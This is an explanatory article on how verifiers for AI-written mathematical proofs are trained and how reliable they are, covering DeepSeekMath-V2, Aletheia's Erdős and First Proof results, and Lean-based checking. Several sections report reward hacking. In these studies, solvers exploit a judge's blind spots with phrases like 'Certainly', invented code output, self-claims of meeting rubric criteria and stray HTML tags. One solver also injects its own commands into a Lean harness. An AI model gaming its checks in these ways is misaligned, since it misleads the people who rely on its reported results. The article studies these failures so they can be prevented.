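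The two errors therefore reduce the gap equally if they occur at random, but their effects differ when the model can control them. Suppose the verifier always accepts flawed proofs that contain a certain confident phrase. Such a proof gets a reward of 1, more than the average correct proof, so training makes the phrase more common. Now suppose the verifier always rejects proofs by induction. A correct proof by induction gets 0, less than the average flawed proof, so the model learns not to use induction. But it can still get rewards by using other sound methods.

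Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse the random case. They call the gap *J*, which is the retention rate minus the false-acceptance rate. If *w* is the share of a model's solutions to a problem that are wrong, then in their model *w* changes at the rate

−*η* × (*J* ÷ *σ*) × *w*² × (1 − *w*)²,

where *η* sets the speed of training and *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. Wrong solutions die out if *J* is positive and take over if it is negative. The rate is also zero when *w* = 1, so a model that never solves a problem learns nothing from it.

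Pessimistic verification can raise or lower *J*. The progressive method raises GPT-5-mini's *J* from 0.578 to 0.666. NVIDIA's panel of 16 judgments had a *J* of only 0.176 on the audited proofs because the panel rejected so many correct proofs.

### How DeepSeek trained a verifier and a solver

*DeepSeekMath-V2* describes how DeepSeek trained a model to check proofs and then to write them. The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked experts to score a sample on the same scale of 0, 0.5 and 1 that NVIDIA's system uses. The verifier had to list the faults in a proof and predict the expert's score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between the two scores.

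The verifier could exploit this reward by predicting the right score for a bad proof while listing faults that didn't exist, and still receive the full reward. The researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so that invented objections lowered the reward. The average rating of the verifier's reports on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. Since the same meta-verifier supplied both the reward and this measurement, the verifier may have partly learned to write reports that the meta-verifier rates highly, even when the faults aren't real.

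The solver's reward came from the verifier. At first the solver tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. The researchers then made it assess each proof it wrote, and set the reward for a properly formatted response to

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score.

The self-assessment score is high if the solver predicts the verifier's score and the meta-verifier approves of the solver's reasons. A solver earns 0 for presenting a fatally flawed proof as correct, 0.24 for reporting the flaw and explaining it well, and 1 for a correct proof with an accurate assessment. But a flawed proof presented as correct can also earn 1 if the verifier misses the flaw.

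As the solver improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new labelled examples. In the last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure replaced the human labellers:

1. The verifier writes several independent reports on a proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each report of a fault several times. The report counts as valid if most of these assessments confirm it.
3. If enough of the reports with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
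4. If no report contains a confirmed fault, the proof is labelled correct. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

As under a veto, a few objections can outweigh many approvals here, but only after the objections are confirmed. In DeepSeek's quality checks, the labels agreed well with expert judgments. But if every report misses an error, the proof gets the label "correct", and the next verifier learns to accept that error.

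### Sixty-four checks, and what they cost

One report can easily miss a subtle error, so on hard problems DeepSeek's model keeps revising until a proof passes all 64 checks or it reaches 16 rounds. It starts with 64 proofs and checks each 64 times, which takes 4,096 calls. Each round then produces 512 revised proofs. If the system also checks each of these 64 times, a round takes about 33,000 calls, and all 16 rounds take more than half a million. The paper doesn't report the monetary cost.

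Human experts graded the best proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks. On the other problems, the model usually identified real faults in its own proofs.

These results show that training on a model's verdicts can produce a strong solver, but they don't test a pessimistic reward. DeepSeek used many checks to label proofs and to search for them, but rewarded the solver with the verifier's score. Similarly, the verifier in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) learned from a meta-verifier's ratings, and the rule that eight checks must all approve a proof was applied only after that training.

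### Experiments with deliberate errors

To separate the effects of the two errors, researchers have corrupted the rewards on tasks where a program can check the answer. None of these experiments uses written proofs. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract decimals. With an accurate verifier, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. The researchers then added one kind of error at a time.

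| Error in the verifier | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random false rejections or false acceptances | Slower learning |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | A longer delay, then learning |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Accuracy stalls |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Accuracy collapses |

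The models found ways around the false rejections. When the verifier rejected English, one model switched to Chinese and the other confused the language detector with repeated words. False acceptances, however, did lasting damage. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports a final accuracy of 64.3% when the verifier wrongly accepted "Certainly" and 0.6% when it wrongly accepted "python", compared with 85.6% for an accurate verifier.

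The two words had different effects because a correct solution can easily begin with "Certainly", whereas to include "python", the model wrote code it couldn't run and made up the output. An error rate measured before training would not have predicted this. The results got worse when Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers the verifier accepted by allowing only those on one side of the right answer.

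False rejections can also do lasting harm. If a verifier rejects every solution in some area of mathematics, the model gets no useful signal there, however long it trains.

Strictness has a smaller advantage when errors are random. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad and colleagues' programming experiments, with *J* held at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors. *When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026) reports corresponding accuracies of 72.0% and 71.8% for a standard noise-correction method.

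Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also varied the two error rates separately in programming tasks, but they warn that their test can't separate the effects. For each group of attempts at a task, they decided at random whether to flip the rewards of good results, and separately whether to flip those of bad ones. If they flipped only one kind, every attempt in the group got the same reward and the model had nothing to learn from. Swapping the two error rates therefore leaves the training signal unchanged. In their main experiment, they reversed all the rewards in randomly chosen groups. With up to 20% of groups reversed, average performance stayed within one point of normal training, although the uncertainty allows for larger losses.

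### Models that learned to fool their judges

Language models used as judges make errors that a solver can learn to trigger. Plesner and colleagues replaced their software tests with a model that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the solver's best score was 87.1%, close to the 90.0% it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the solver's best score was 70.4%, and the judge's rewards kept rising while real performance fell. Both judges accepted over 90% of the correct results, so a high acceptance rate did not prevent the decline with the smaller judge. These results come from only one training run per judge.

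Accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't guarantee that a verifier is safe to use as a training reward either. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a small judge of mathematical answers had done well on such tests before its rewards were used to train a solver. After about 450 training steps, its rewards diverged from those of GPT-4o, the reference judge, and the solver's real accuracy later collapsed.

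*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a crude trick, in which a solver fooled its judge with extra brackets and HTML tags. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a trick more relevant to proofs. The solver's responses increasingly included claims that they met the grading criteria, even when the required derivation was missing, and the judge could still give them high scores. The scores fell when a judge regraded such responses with instructions to ignore the claims and quote evidence for each criterion.

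Stronger judges reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a solver trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge got worse after step 200, while one trained with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B kept improving until the end of training. But the stronger judge still gave credit that a panel of reference models rejected.

Training on formal proofs has run into the same difficulty. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) tested small models that predict Lean's verdict to save time. By step 250, two of the weaker predictors were accepting 74.1% and 99.6% of wrong proofs. The solver in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) could exploit a reward based on Lean itself because the program around Lean let it add its own commands and definitions. The share of accepted proofs rose sharply around step 80, and the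 researchers had to repair the check before they resumed training.

### Too sparse or too easy to exploit

A strict reward can leave a solver with nothing to learn from. Suppose 5% of a solver's proofs for a problem are correct and it makes 16 attempts. If GPT-5-mini checks each proof once, the chance that at least one correct proof earns a reward is 53%. With a verifier that accepts only 18.7% of correct proofs, as NVIDIA's panel did in the audit, the chance is 14%.

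Averaging several checks gives partial credit instead. The next table compares the expected values of two rewards for invented proofs. One is the share of eight independent checks that approve the proof, and the other is 1 if all eight approve and 0 otherwise.

| Proof | Chance of passing one check | Average reward | Veto reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Flawed but plausible | 60% | 0.60 | 0.02 |
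| Obviously wrong | 20% | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Flawed, in a shared blind spot | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The veto separates the correct proof from the plausible one much more sharply than the average does. But on a hard problem where every attempt is flawed, the veto gives almost all of them zero reward, while the average moves the solver towards the plausible ones. That could be a step towards a correct proof, or the solver could just be learning to write more persuasively. The veto also gives the solver more reason to exploit a blind spot in the verifier, because a proof that does so gets 2.3 times the reward of a correct proof under the veto, but only 1.1 times under the average.

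Partial credit does work when the checks are reliable. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) found that rewarding both single steps and whole proofs worked better than rewarding either alone. Lean checked the steps, so a plausible but false step received no reward.

*QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented open system for proofs in prose, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with partial credit. GPT-OSS-20B graded each proof from 0 to 7 against a marking scheme. Of five sets of grading instructions, the researchers chose a strict one because its grades were closest to those of human graders. They subtracted each problem's average grade before making this comparison, since training depends on the differences between attempts. A judge that takes one point off every proof therefore does no harm, so a grader can be strict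 without making rewards sparse. The researchers also removed problems that the original model never solved, so training excluded the hardest ones.

The gains from reinforcement learning were uneven. Training the model to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2 first brought it to 39.5% on IMO-ProofBench and 33.3% on a second collection, ProofBench. Reinforcement learning then raised these scores to 40.0% and 44.9%. An experienced evaluator read a sample of the proofs and found no clear sign that the model was exploiting weaknesses in Gemini 3 Pro's grading of the final tests. But the judge during training was GPT-OSS-20B, and the model may still have learned to exploit that judge's weaknesses.

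Another approach is to learn only from rejections. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats a rejected answer as wrong and an accepted one as undecided, because rejections are more reliable. This removes the direct reward for a false acceptance. But when a model judged its own answers to olympiad problems, it flagged only 9–13% of the wrong ones, so most errors would go unpenalized.

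No published experiment appears to have compared a veto with an average over the same checks as rewards for training the same solver. Huang and colleagues tested pessimistic verification for judging and solving, but not as a training reward. Gupta and Joshi, whose review covers work up to September 2026, list methods for combining several judges as untested in reinforcement learning. Qu and colleagues suggest starting with a lenient grader and gradually tightening its penalties, but left that experiment for later.

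## How have strict filters performed on research mathematics?

Tests on research mathematics can measure how often the proofs a filter accepts are correct, but they seldom show how many correct proofs it rejected. Few people can judge a proof of a research problem, and they usually read only the accepted ones. For competition problems, graders can check every proof, including those the filter rejects.

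### Seven hundred Erdős problems

The 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős left behind many problems, which Thomas Bloom collects in an online database. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to solve the open ones with Aletheia, the Google DeepMind agent whose proofs Sun used as test cases. One part of Aletheia writes proofs and another checks them in ordinary mathematical language. If no proof passes, Aletheia returns no solution. In December 2025 the team ran it on the 700 problems that the database then listed as open, and mathematicians graded the responses.

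| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Open problems | 700 |
| Responses that Aletheia returned as potentially correct | 212 |
| Responses that people could grade as correct or incorrect | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 |

Aletheia's coverage was 30%. Its reliability was 31.5%, or 6.5% if a proof also has to answer the question that Erdős meant to ask.

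Nobody graded the drafts that Aletheia rejected, so the share of correct proofs it kept and the benefit of filtering are both unknown. If Aletheia had a draft for each of the other 488 problems and all of those drafts were wrong, filtering raised the share of correct proofs from 9% (63 of 688) to 31.5% (63 of 200). If the rejected drafts were correct as often as the accepted ones, filtering only reduced the number of drafts to read.

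The human grading was also a filter. Most of the initial graders were not specialists in the relevant fields, and they aimed to shorten the list quickly, even if this made their judgments noisier. They left 27 candidates for the specialists to study closely. Some of the 137 responses labelled flawed could therefore be correct.

Fifty of the 63 technically correct proofs were mathematically meaningless because they answered a flawed or misread version of the problem. Some problem statements had lost a condition in transcription or had been wrong in Erdős's own papers. More often, Aletheia misinterpreted a technical term, such as "convolution" or "completeness", because it lacked the database's definitions. More checks of the same kind would not have helped much, since each would have started from the same wording.

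The 13 remaining results took the most work. The team spent longer finding out whether a solution was already in the literature, and whether it addressed the intended problem, than checking the mathematics. Eight of the 13 had earlier solutions. The other five seemed new, though the team had once counted nine. Two of the five solved a whole problem and three solved part of one. According to the team's experts, none of the five would merit a research paper by itself.

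### Twelve candidates for First Proof

The mathematicians who contribute problems to First Proof already have unpublished proofs of them. They know that each problem is solvable and what it means, which avoids some of the difficulties with the Erdős problems. The organizers released the first ten problems on February 5, 2026, and published the solutions eight days later. *First Proof Second Batch* explains that the organizers treated this batch as an experiment and did not grade submissions.

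In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Aletheia, built on different Gemini models. When a proof passed Aletheia's own verifier, Gemini 3 Deep Think checked it line by line and labelled it correct, wrong or fixable. It then rewrote any proof it had labelled fixable. No human edited the proofs or gave the models mathematical help.

Both versions returned nothing for problems 1, 3, 4 and 6. Version B had found an answer to problem 3, but the final check rejected it. Both versions returned a candidate for each of the other six problems, and the researchers asked mathematicians, some partly affiliated with Google, to judge the candidates.

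| Problem | Aletheia A | Aletheia B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misinterpreted the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |

Nine of the 12 candidates were correct, a reliability of 75%. With so few proofs, the true figure could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. The observed 75% is much higher than the 31.5% for the Erdős problems. Feng and colleagues had improved both the agent and its models in between, but the problems were also different, so a better filter may not be the main reason for the increase.

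The team's headline result was that Aletheia solved six problems in a "best of 2" evaluation. The researchers chose the preferred solution to each problem themselves and acknowledge that they drew on their own expertise to do so. A user who picked one of the two candidates at random for each problem would have had 4.5 correct proofs on average. InfoQ (2026) reported that experts had approved "6 of the 10 proposed solutions", but there were 12 proposed solutions to six problems, and three were wrong or inadequate.

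The flawed proof of problem 7 contains the error about Euler characteristics described earlier. The final check marked the proof as fixable and rewrote it, but the fatal error remained. A strict veto would have counted "fixable" as an objection and rejected the proof. It would also have rejected version A's solution to problem 5, which the same check rewrote and the experts then judged correct. That would have left ten candidates, eight of them correct, and correct proofs for five problems instead of six.

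Problem 7 took about ten times as much computation as the team had seen on earlier problems, partly because the solver and verifier needed more rounds before a proof passed. Repeated revision might eventually get a flawed proof past the filter. But version B's proof of the same problem was correct, so a long search doesn't by itself show that a proof is wrong.

The experts disagreed on problem 8 because they differed over how much detail a proof needs. Three specialists in symplectic geometry and two mathematicians from neighbouring fields accepted version B's proof. One specialist and one other mathematician considered it incomplete. None of the seven found an error, but most thought parts of the argument were vague, and they interpreted the standard of "publishable after minor revisions" differently.

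Some early human verdicts also changed. Three experts approved version A's proof of problem 8 after a quick reading, but closer study revealed gaps. Version B's proof of problem 7 was correct, but before the deadline the team had guessed it was wrong, because it had appeared late and earlier solutions of such complexity had usually failed.

### What an abstention is worth to a reviewer

Feng and colleagues consider reliability the main obstacle to using AI more widely in research mathematics. They suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer solutions in return for fewer wrong ones, because expert time is scarce. In the Erdős study, reviewers had to look at 3.4 responses for each technically correct proof and 16 for each one that answered the intended question. On First Proof, they read 1.3 candidates for each correct proof.

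OpenAI took a different approach to the same ten problems by publishing attempts from an internal model it had run on all of them. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that the correctness of these attempts is hard to establish without expert review. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first claimed six likely solutions and then withdrew one. Experts have to find the correct proofs among such attempts themselves, but a failed attempt may still contain a useful idea, which an abstention never does.

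Abstaining saves work only if the system declines problems it would otherwise get wrong. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports the results of First Proof's third batch, which gave each of five systems 24 hours and one submission per problem. Siege, a system that uses Claude Opus 5.5, declined five of the ten problems, and referees judged three of its five submissions correct. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems and ProofCouncil solved nine, so abstaining did not make Siege's submissions more reliable than theirs. However, the systems use different underlying models, and five submissions are too few to show much about how well a filter works.

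The referees' scores in this batch ranged from −1 to 1, and a declined problem scored zero. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, then under the decision rule from an earlier section, a system should submit any proof that is more than 50% likely to be correct. A mathematician with limited time might set a much higher threshold. The published count of correct solutions includes only submissions that scored at least 0.5. It gives a system no reason to abstain, because a declined problem and a wrong proof both add nothing to the count.

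*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the second and third batches into a single success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that its system submitted eight proofs for the nine second-batch problems in its analysis. Referees accepted six with at most minor revisions and rejected two. A single query to GPT-5.5 Pro solved four of the nine, at about $12 per problem compared with $350 for ProofCouncil. ProofCouncil's two additional solutions therefore cost about $3,000 more in total. This comparison is between whole systems, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from checking.

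The ninth submission is missing because OpenAI's interface timed out repeatedly and ProofCouncil never recovered, not because ProofCouncil decided to abstain. Aletheia's abstentions on First Proof also include runs that reached the time limit. *Viva La Vida* describes a related problem inside a verifier panel. The Gemini and GPT verifiers rejected a proof for mathematical reasons, while the Claude verifier returned a technical error. The system recorded all three as rejections, so the stored result looked unanimous. Withholding a proof after a technical failure is safe, but a reviewer who wants to know whether the proof is wrong needs to see the reason for each rejection.

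A model can also identify a gap in its own proof. In *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, Huang (2026), who built the revision loop with Yang, had a model plan, write, then criticize and repair a proof of a recent theorem. The theorem disproves a conjecture about how small the sets of sums and products of a set of numbers can both be. Web search was off, and the model predated the first public proof. The model wrote a correct proof in seven of eight trials and identified the gap it could not close in the eighth.

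None of the seven finished proofs was wrong, but with so few, the true rate of false acceptances could still be as high as about a third. The model also had the information that the theorem was true, which removes one source of error present in work on open problems. The review in the failed trial took 56,400 reasoning tokens, compared with an average of 17,400 in the successful ones. Huang suggests that unusually high token use in the later steps is a sign that the model is still looking for a proof. A filter could use this as an additional warning with little extra compute.

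### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

OpenAI's October 2026 release was much larger than any of these tests, with 722 manuscripts reporting solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so about 9% led to a published result. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, adds that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

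The number of problems tried is useful to know because companies often announce successes without saying how many attempts failed. But these figures don't show what happened to the other 3,600 or so problems. The model may have found no proof, admitted a gap, or written a proof that a later check rejected. As with the Erdős problems, it is impossible to calculate how many correct proofs the selection discarded.

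The evidence about wrong proofs is also incomplete. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew are 0.4% of the total, but this is a minimum for the share of wrong proofs, because the company withdrew them within a day, when outside experts could have read only a small part of the collection. Retraction Watch reported that the same sign error affected all three, so for some purposes they count as one mistake. When results in a collection build on one another, a single false acceptance can invalidate several papers.

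Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, reports OpenAI's warning that the degree of verification varied and that results without a formal proof might contain errors. A program can check the Lean proofs that OpenAI released with some of the results, but people have to read the other manuscripts. Reading 100 manuscripts once would take 150 hours at the 90 minutes a grader needed for a competition solution, and a research paper usually takes far longer.

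OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study on how to release the results. It published them in an online repository with rules for revisions and citations, where it also keeps a public log of changes. Such a log can't replace a filter, but it lets readers find out when a proof that passed it has since failed.

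### How a proof checker accepts a proof

Formal proof is the strictest filter available. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. One invalid step is enough to reject the whole proof, just as one credible objection is in pessimistic verification. But the kernel's result is the same every time and doesn't depend on whether a step looks plausible, so repeating the check adds nothing.

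The research group Epoch AI uses this filter in a benchmark that Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, introduce. It contains 68 conjectures based on Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs the Erdős database, chose them for their difficulty and interest. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. The benchmark relies on Comparator, a checker from the organization that develops Lean, which works as follows:

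1. It takes a trusted formal statement of the conjecture and the model's submission, and compiles each in an isolated environment.
2. It confirms that the submission proves exactly the trusted statement, and that every definition behind the statement is unchanged.
3. It confirms that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A placeholder for a missing argument counts as an additional axiom, so an unfinished proof fails.
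4. It runs the entire proof through the kernel again, without trusting anything that the model's own copy of Lean produced.

Without these precautions, a solver can redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or switch off part of the checking. The filter is still imperfect, since users have to trust the kernel, Comparator and its isolated environments. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes an open library of formal problem statements, mentions a kernel exploit that has since been fixed.

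Adamczewski and Bloom give several reasons for requiring Lean. Other benchmarks of open problems ask for an object that a program can test, such as a graph or an algorithm, but most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement. A numerical test may provide only evidence, not a proof. The test programs can also be wrong, and one such benchmark dropped two problems in July 2026 because its programs could not recognize correct solutions reliably enough. If the requested object doesn't exist, a model can't complete the task, whereas in Lean it can prove that the conjecture is false.

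First Proof avoids these problems by using human referees, but they have to repeat the work for every new system. In its second batch, 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions. Unlike a proof checker, referees can assess novelty and explanation, and can ask for a revision.

### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given. A person or a model has to translate the original question into Lean, and Lean accepts a valid proof even if the translation is wrong.

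Part of Erdős problem 741 concerns the "density" of a set of numbers, a word with more than one reasonable meaning. Adamczewski and Bloom describe how a formal proof-search agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density. The version for lower density remains open. Lean therefore accepted both a disproof and a proof of what looks like a single question when stated in English.

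Even a faithful translation into Lean may not capture the intended problem. In the Erdős study, Aletheia correctly solved problem 75 as stated in the database, which had copied it accurately from one of Erdős's papers. Outside experts then pointed out that Erdős's own formulation did not express what he had intended. Lean would have accepted a proof of that formulation. Feng and colleagues also note that formal verification can't show whether a solution is already in the literature.

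For the new benchmark, Bloom reviewed the 18 statements that a model had translated and chose among existing versions where there were several. The other 50 came from the library that *Formal Conjectures* describes. Checking a statement takes far less time than checking a long proof, but still requires someone who knows what the problem is supposed to mean.

### Correct proofs that a formal filter loses

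Lean can't accept a correct prose proof until someone formalizes it. If the proof depends on standard results that are missing from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, the model has to recreate them. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that this can take more work than the argument itself. Some conjectures are hard even to state with Mathlib's definitions. A score on their benchmark therefore measures skill in formalization as well as mathematics, and it may substantially understate the model's mathematical ability.

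*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) tested a system for checking students' proofs in an undergraduate linear algebra course. Language models translate each step of a proof into Lean and try to prove it there, and the system then explains the result in ordinary language. Experts reviewed 137 proofs by 23 students. Of the 56 that were fully correct, LeanSide marked 11 as containing an error and four as incomplete. It therefore retained 73% of the correct proofs, and it rarely accepted a wrong or incomplete one.

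LeanSide wrongly rejected only 4% of the correct steps that it had translated faithfully. But the proofs averaged more than eight steps, and if each step of a correct eight-step proof independently has a 4% chance of being rejected, at least one is rejected 28% of the time. A filter that requires every step to pass can therefore reject many correct proofs even if it wrongly rejects few steps.

Some steps failed because a student used an uncommon strategy that the system had no prepared lemmas for. Others failed because the student left a convention unstated. For example, a student might write a matrix as a product, *P* = *U*Σ*V*, without giving the dimensions of the factors. A human reader would understand from context that the factors are matrices, but the system could translate them as ordinary numbers.

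Translation can also hide an error, because the Lean proof may be valid while the prose proof is still wrong. Of 117 incorrect steps, the system translated 22 unfaithfully. In 12 of those, a small mistake, such as a missing transpose, kept the formal statement from compiling. The model revised its translation until it compiled, and so corrected the student's mistake despite instructions not to.

These figures don't estimate how many correct research proofs a Lean filter would reject. Guo and colleagues chose fast models to give students quick feedback, and they judged correctness by the course's marking standard. A stronger model with more time should fail less often on linear algebra, but research proofs are longer and depend on much more background that Mathlib may lack.

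### The pace of formalization in 2026

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (January 2026) describes the first recognized case of an AI system solving, on its own, an Erdős problem with no known earlier solution. The proof was in Lean, which gave mathematicians confidence that it was correct but made it hard to understand. The author therefore wrote a readable version with help from ChatGPT and checked it by hand.

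By August, models were formalizing proofs that already existed in prose. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results by an internal version of Astra on ten problems from fields as different as group theory and lattice cryptography. People used the model to prepare the arguments as manuscripts, and the model then formalized each one in Lean. This order is more useful for filtering because the solver can search for a proof in ordinary language and use Lean as a final check.

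These milestones don't measure a steady rate of improvement, because the problems, models and budgets differed. They do weaken the objection Feng and colleagues raised at the start of the year, that the small amount of formalized literature severely limited what a model could prove in Lean, but the limit has not disappeared. On Epoch AI's 68 conjectures, with one attempt and up to $300 and 72 hours for each, GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two conjectures, and the other four systems scored zero. Those conjectures are among the hardest that Erdős left, so in most cases the models may not have found a proof at all. The scores don't show how many correct arguments, if any, the models found but failed to formalize.
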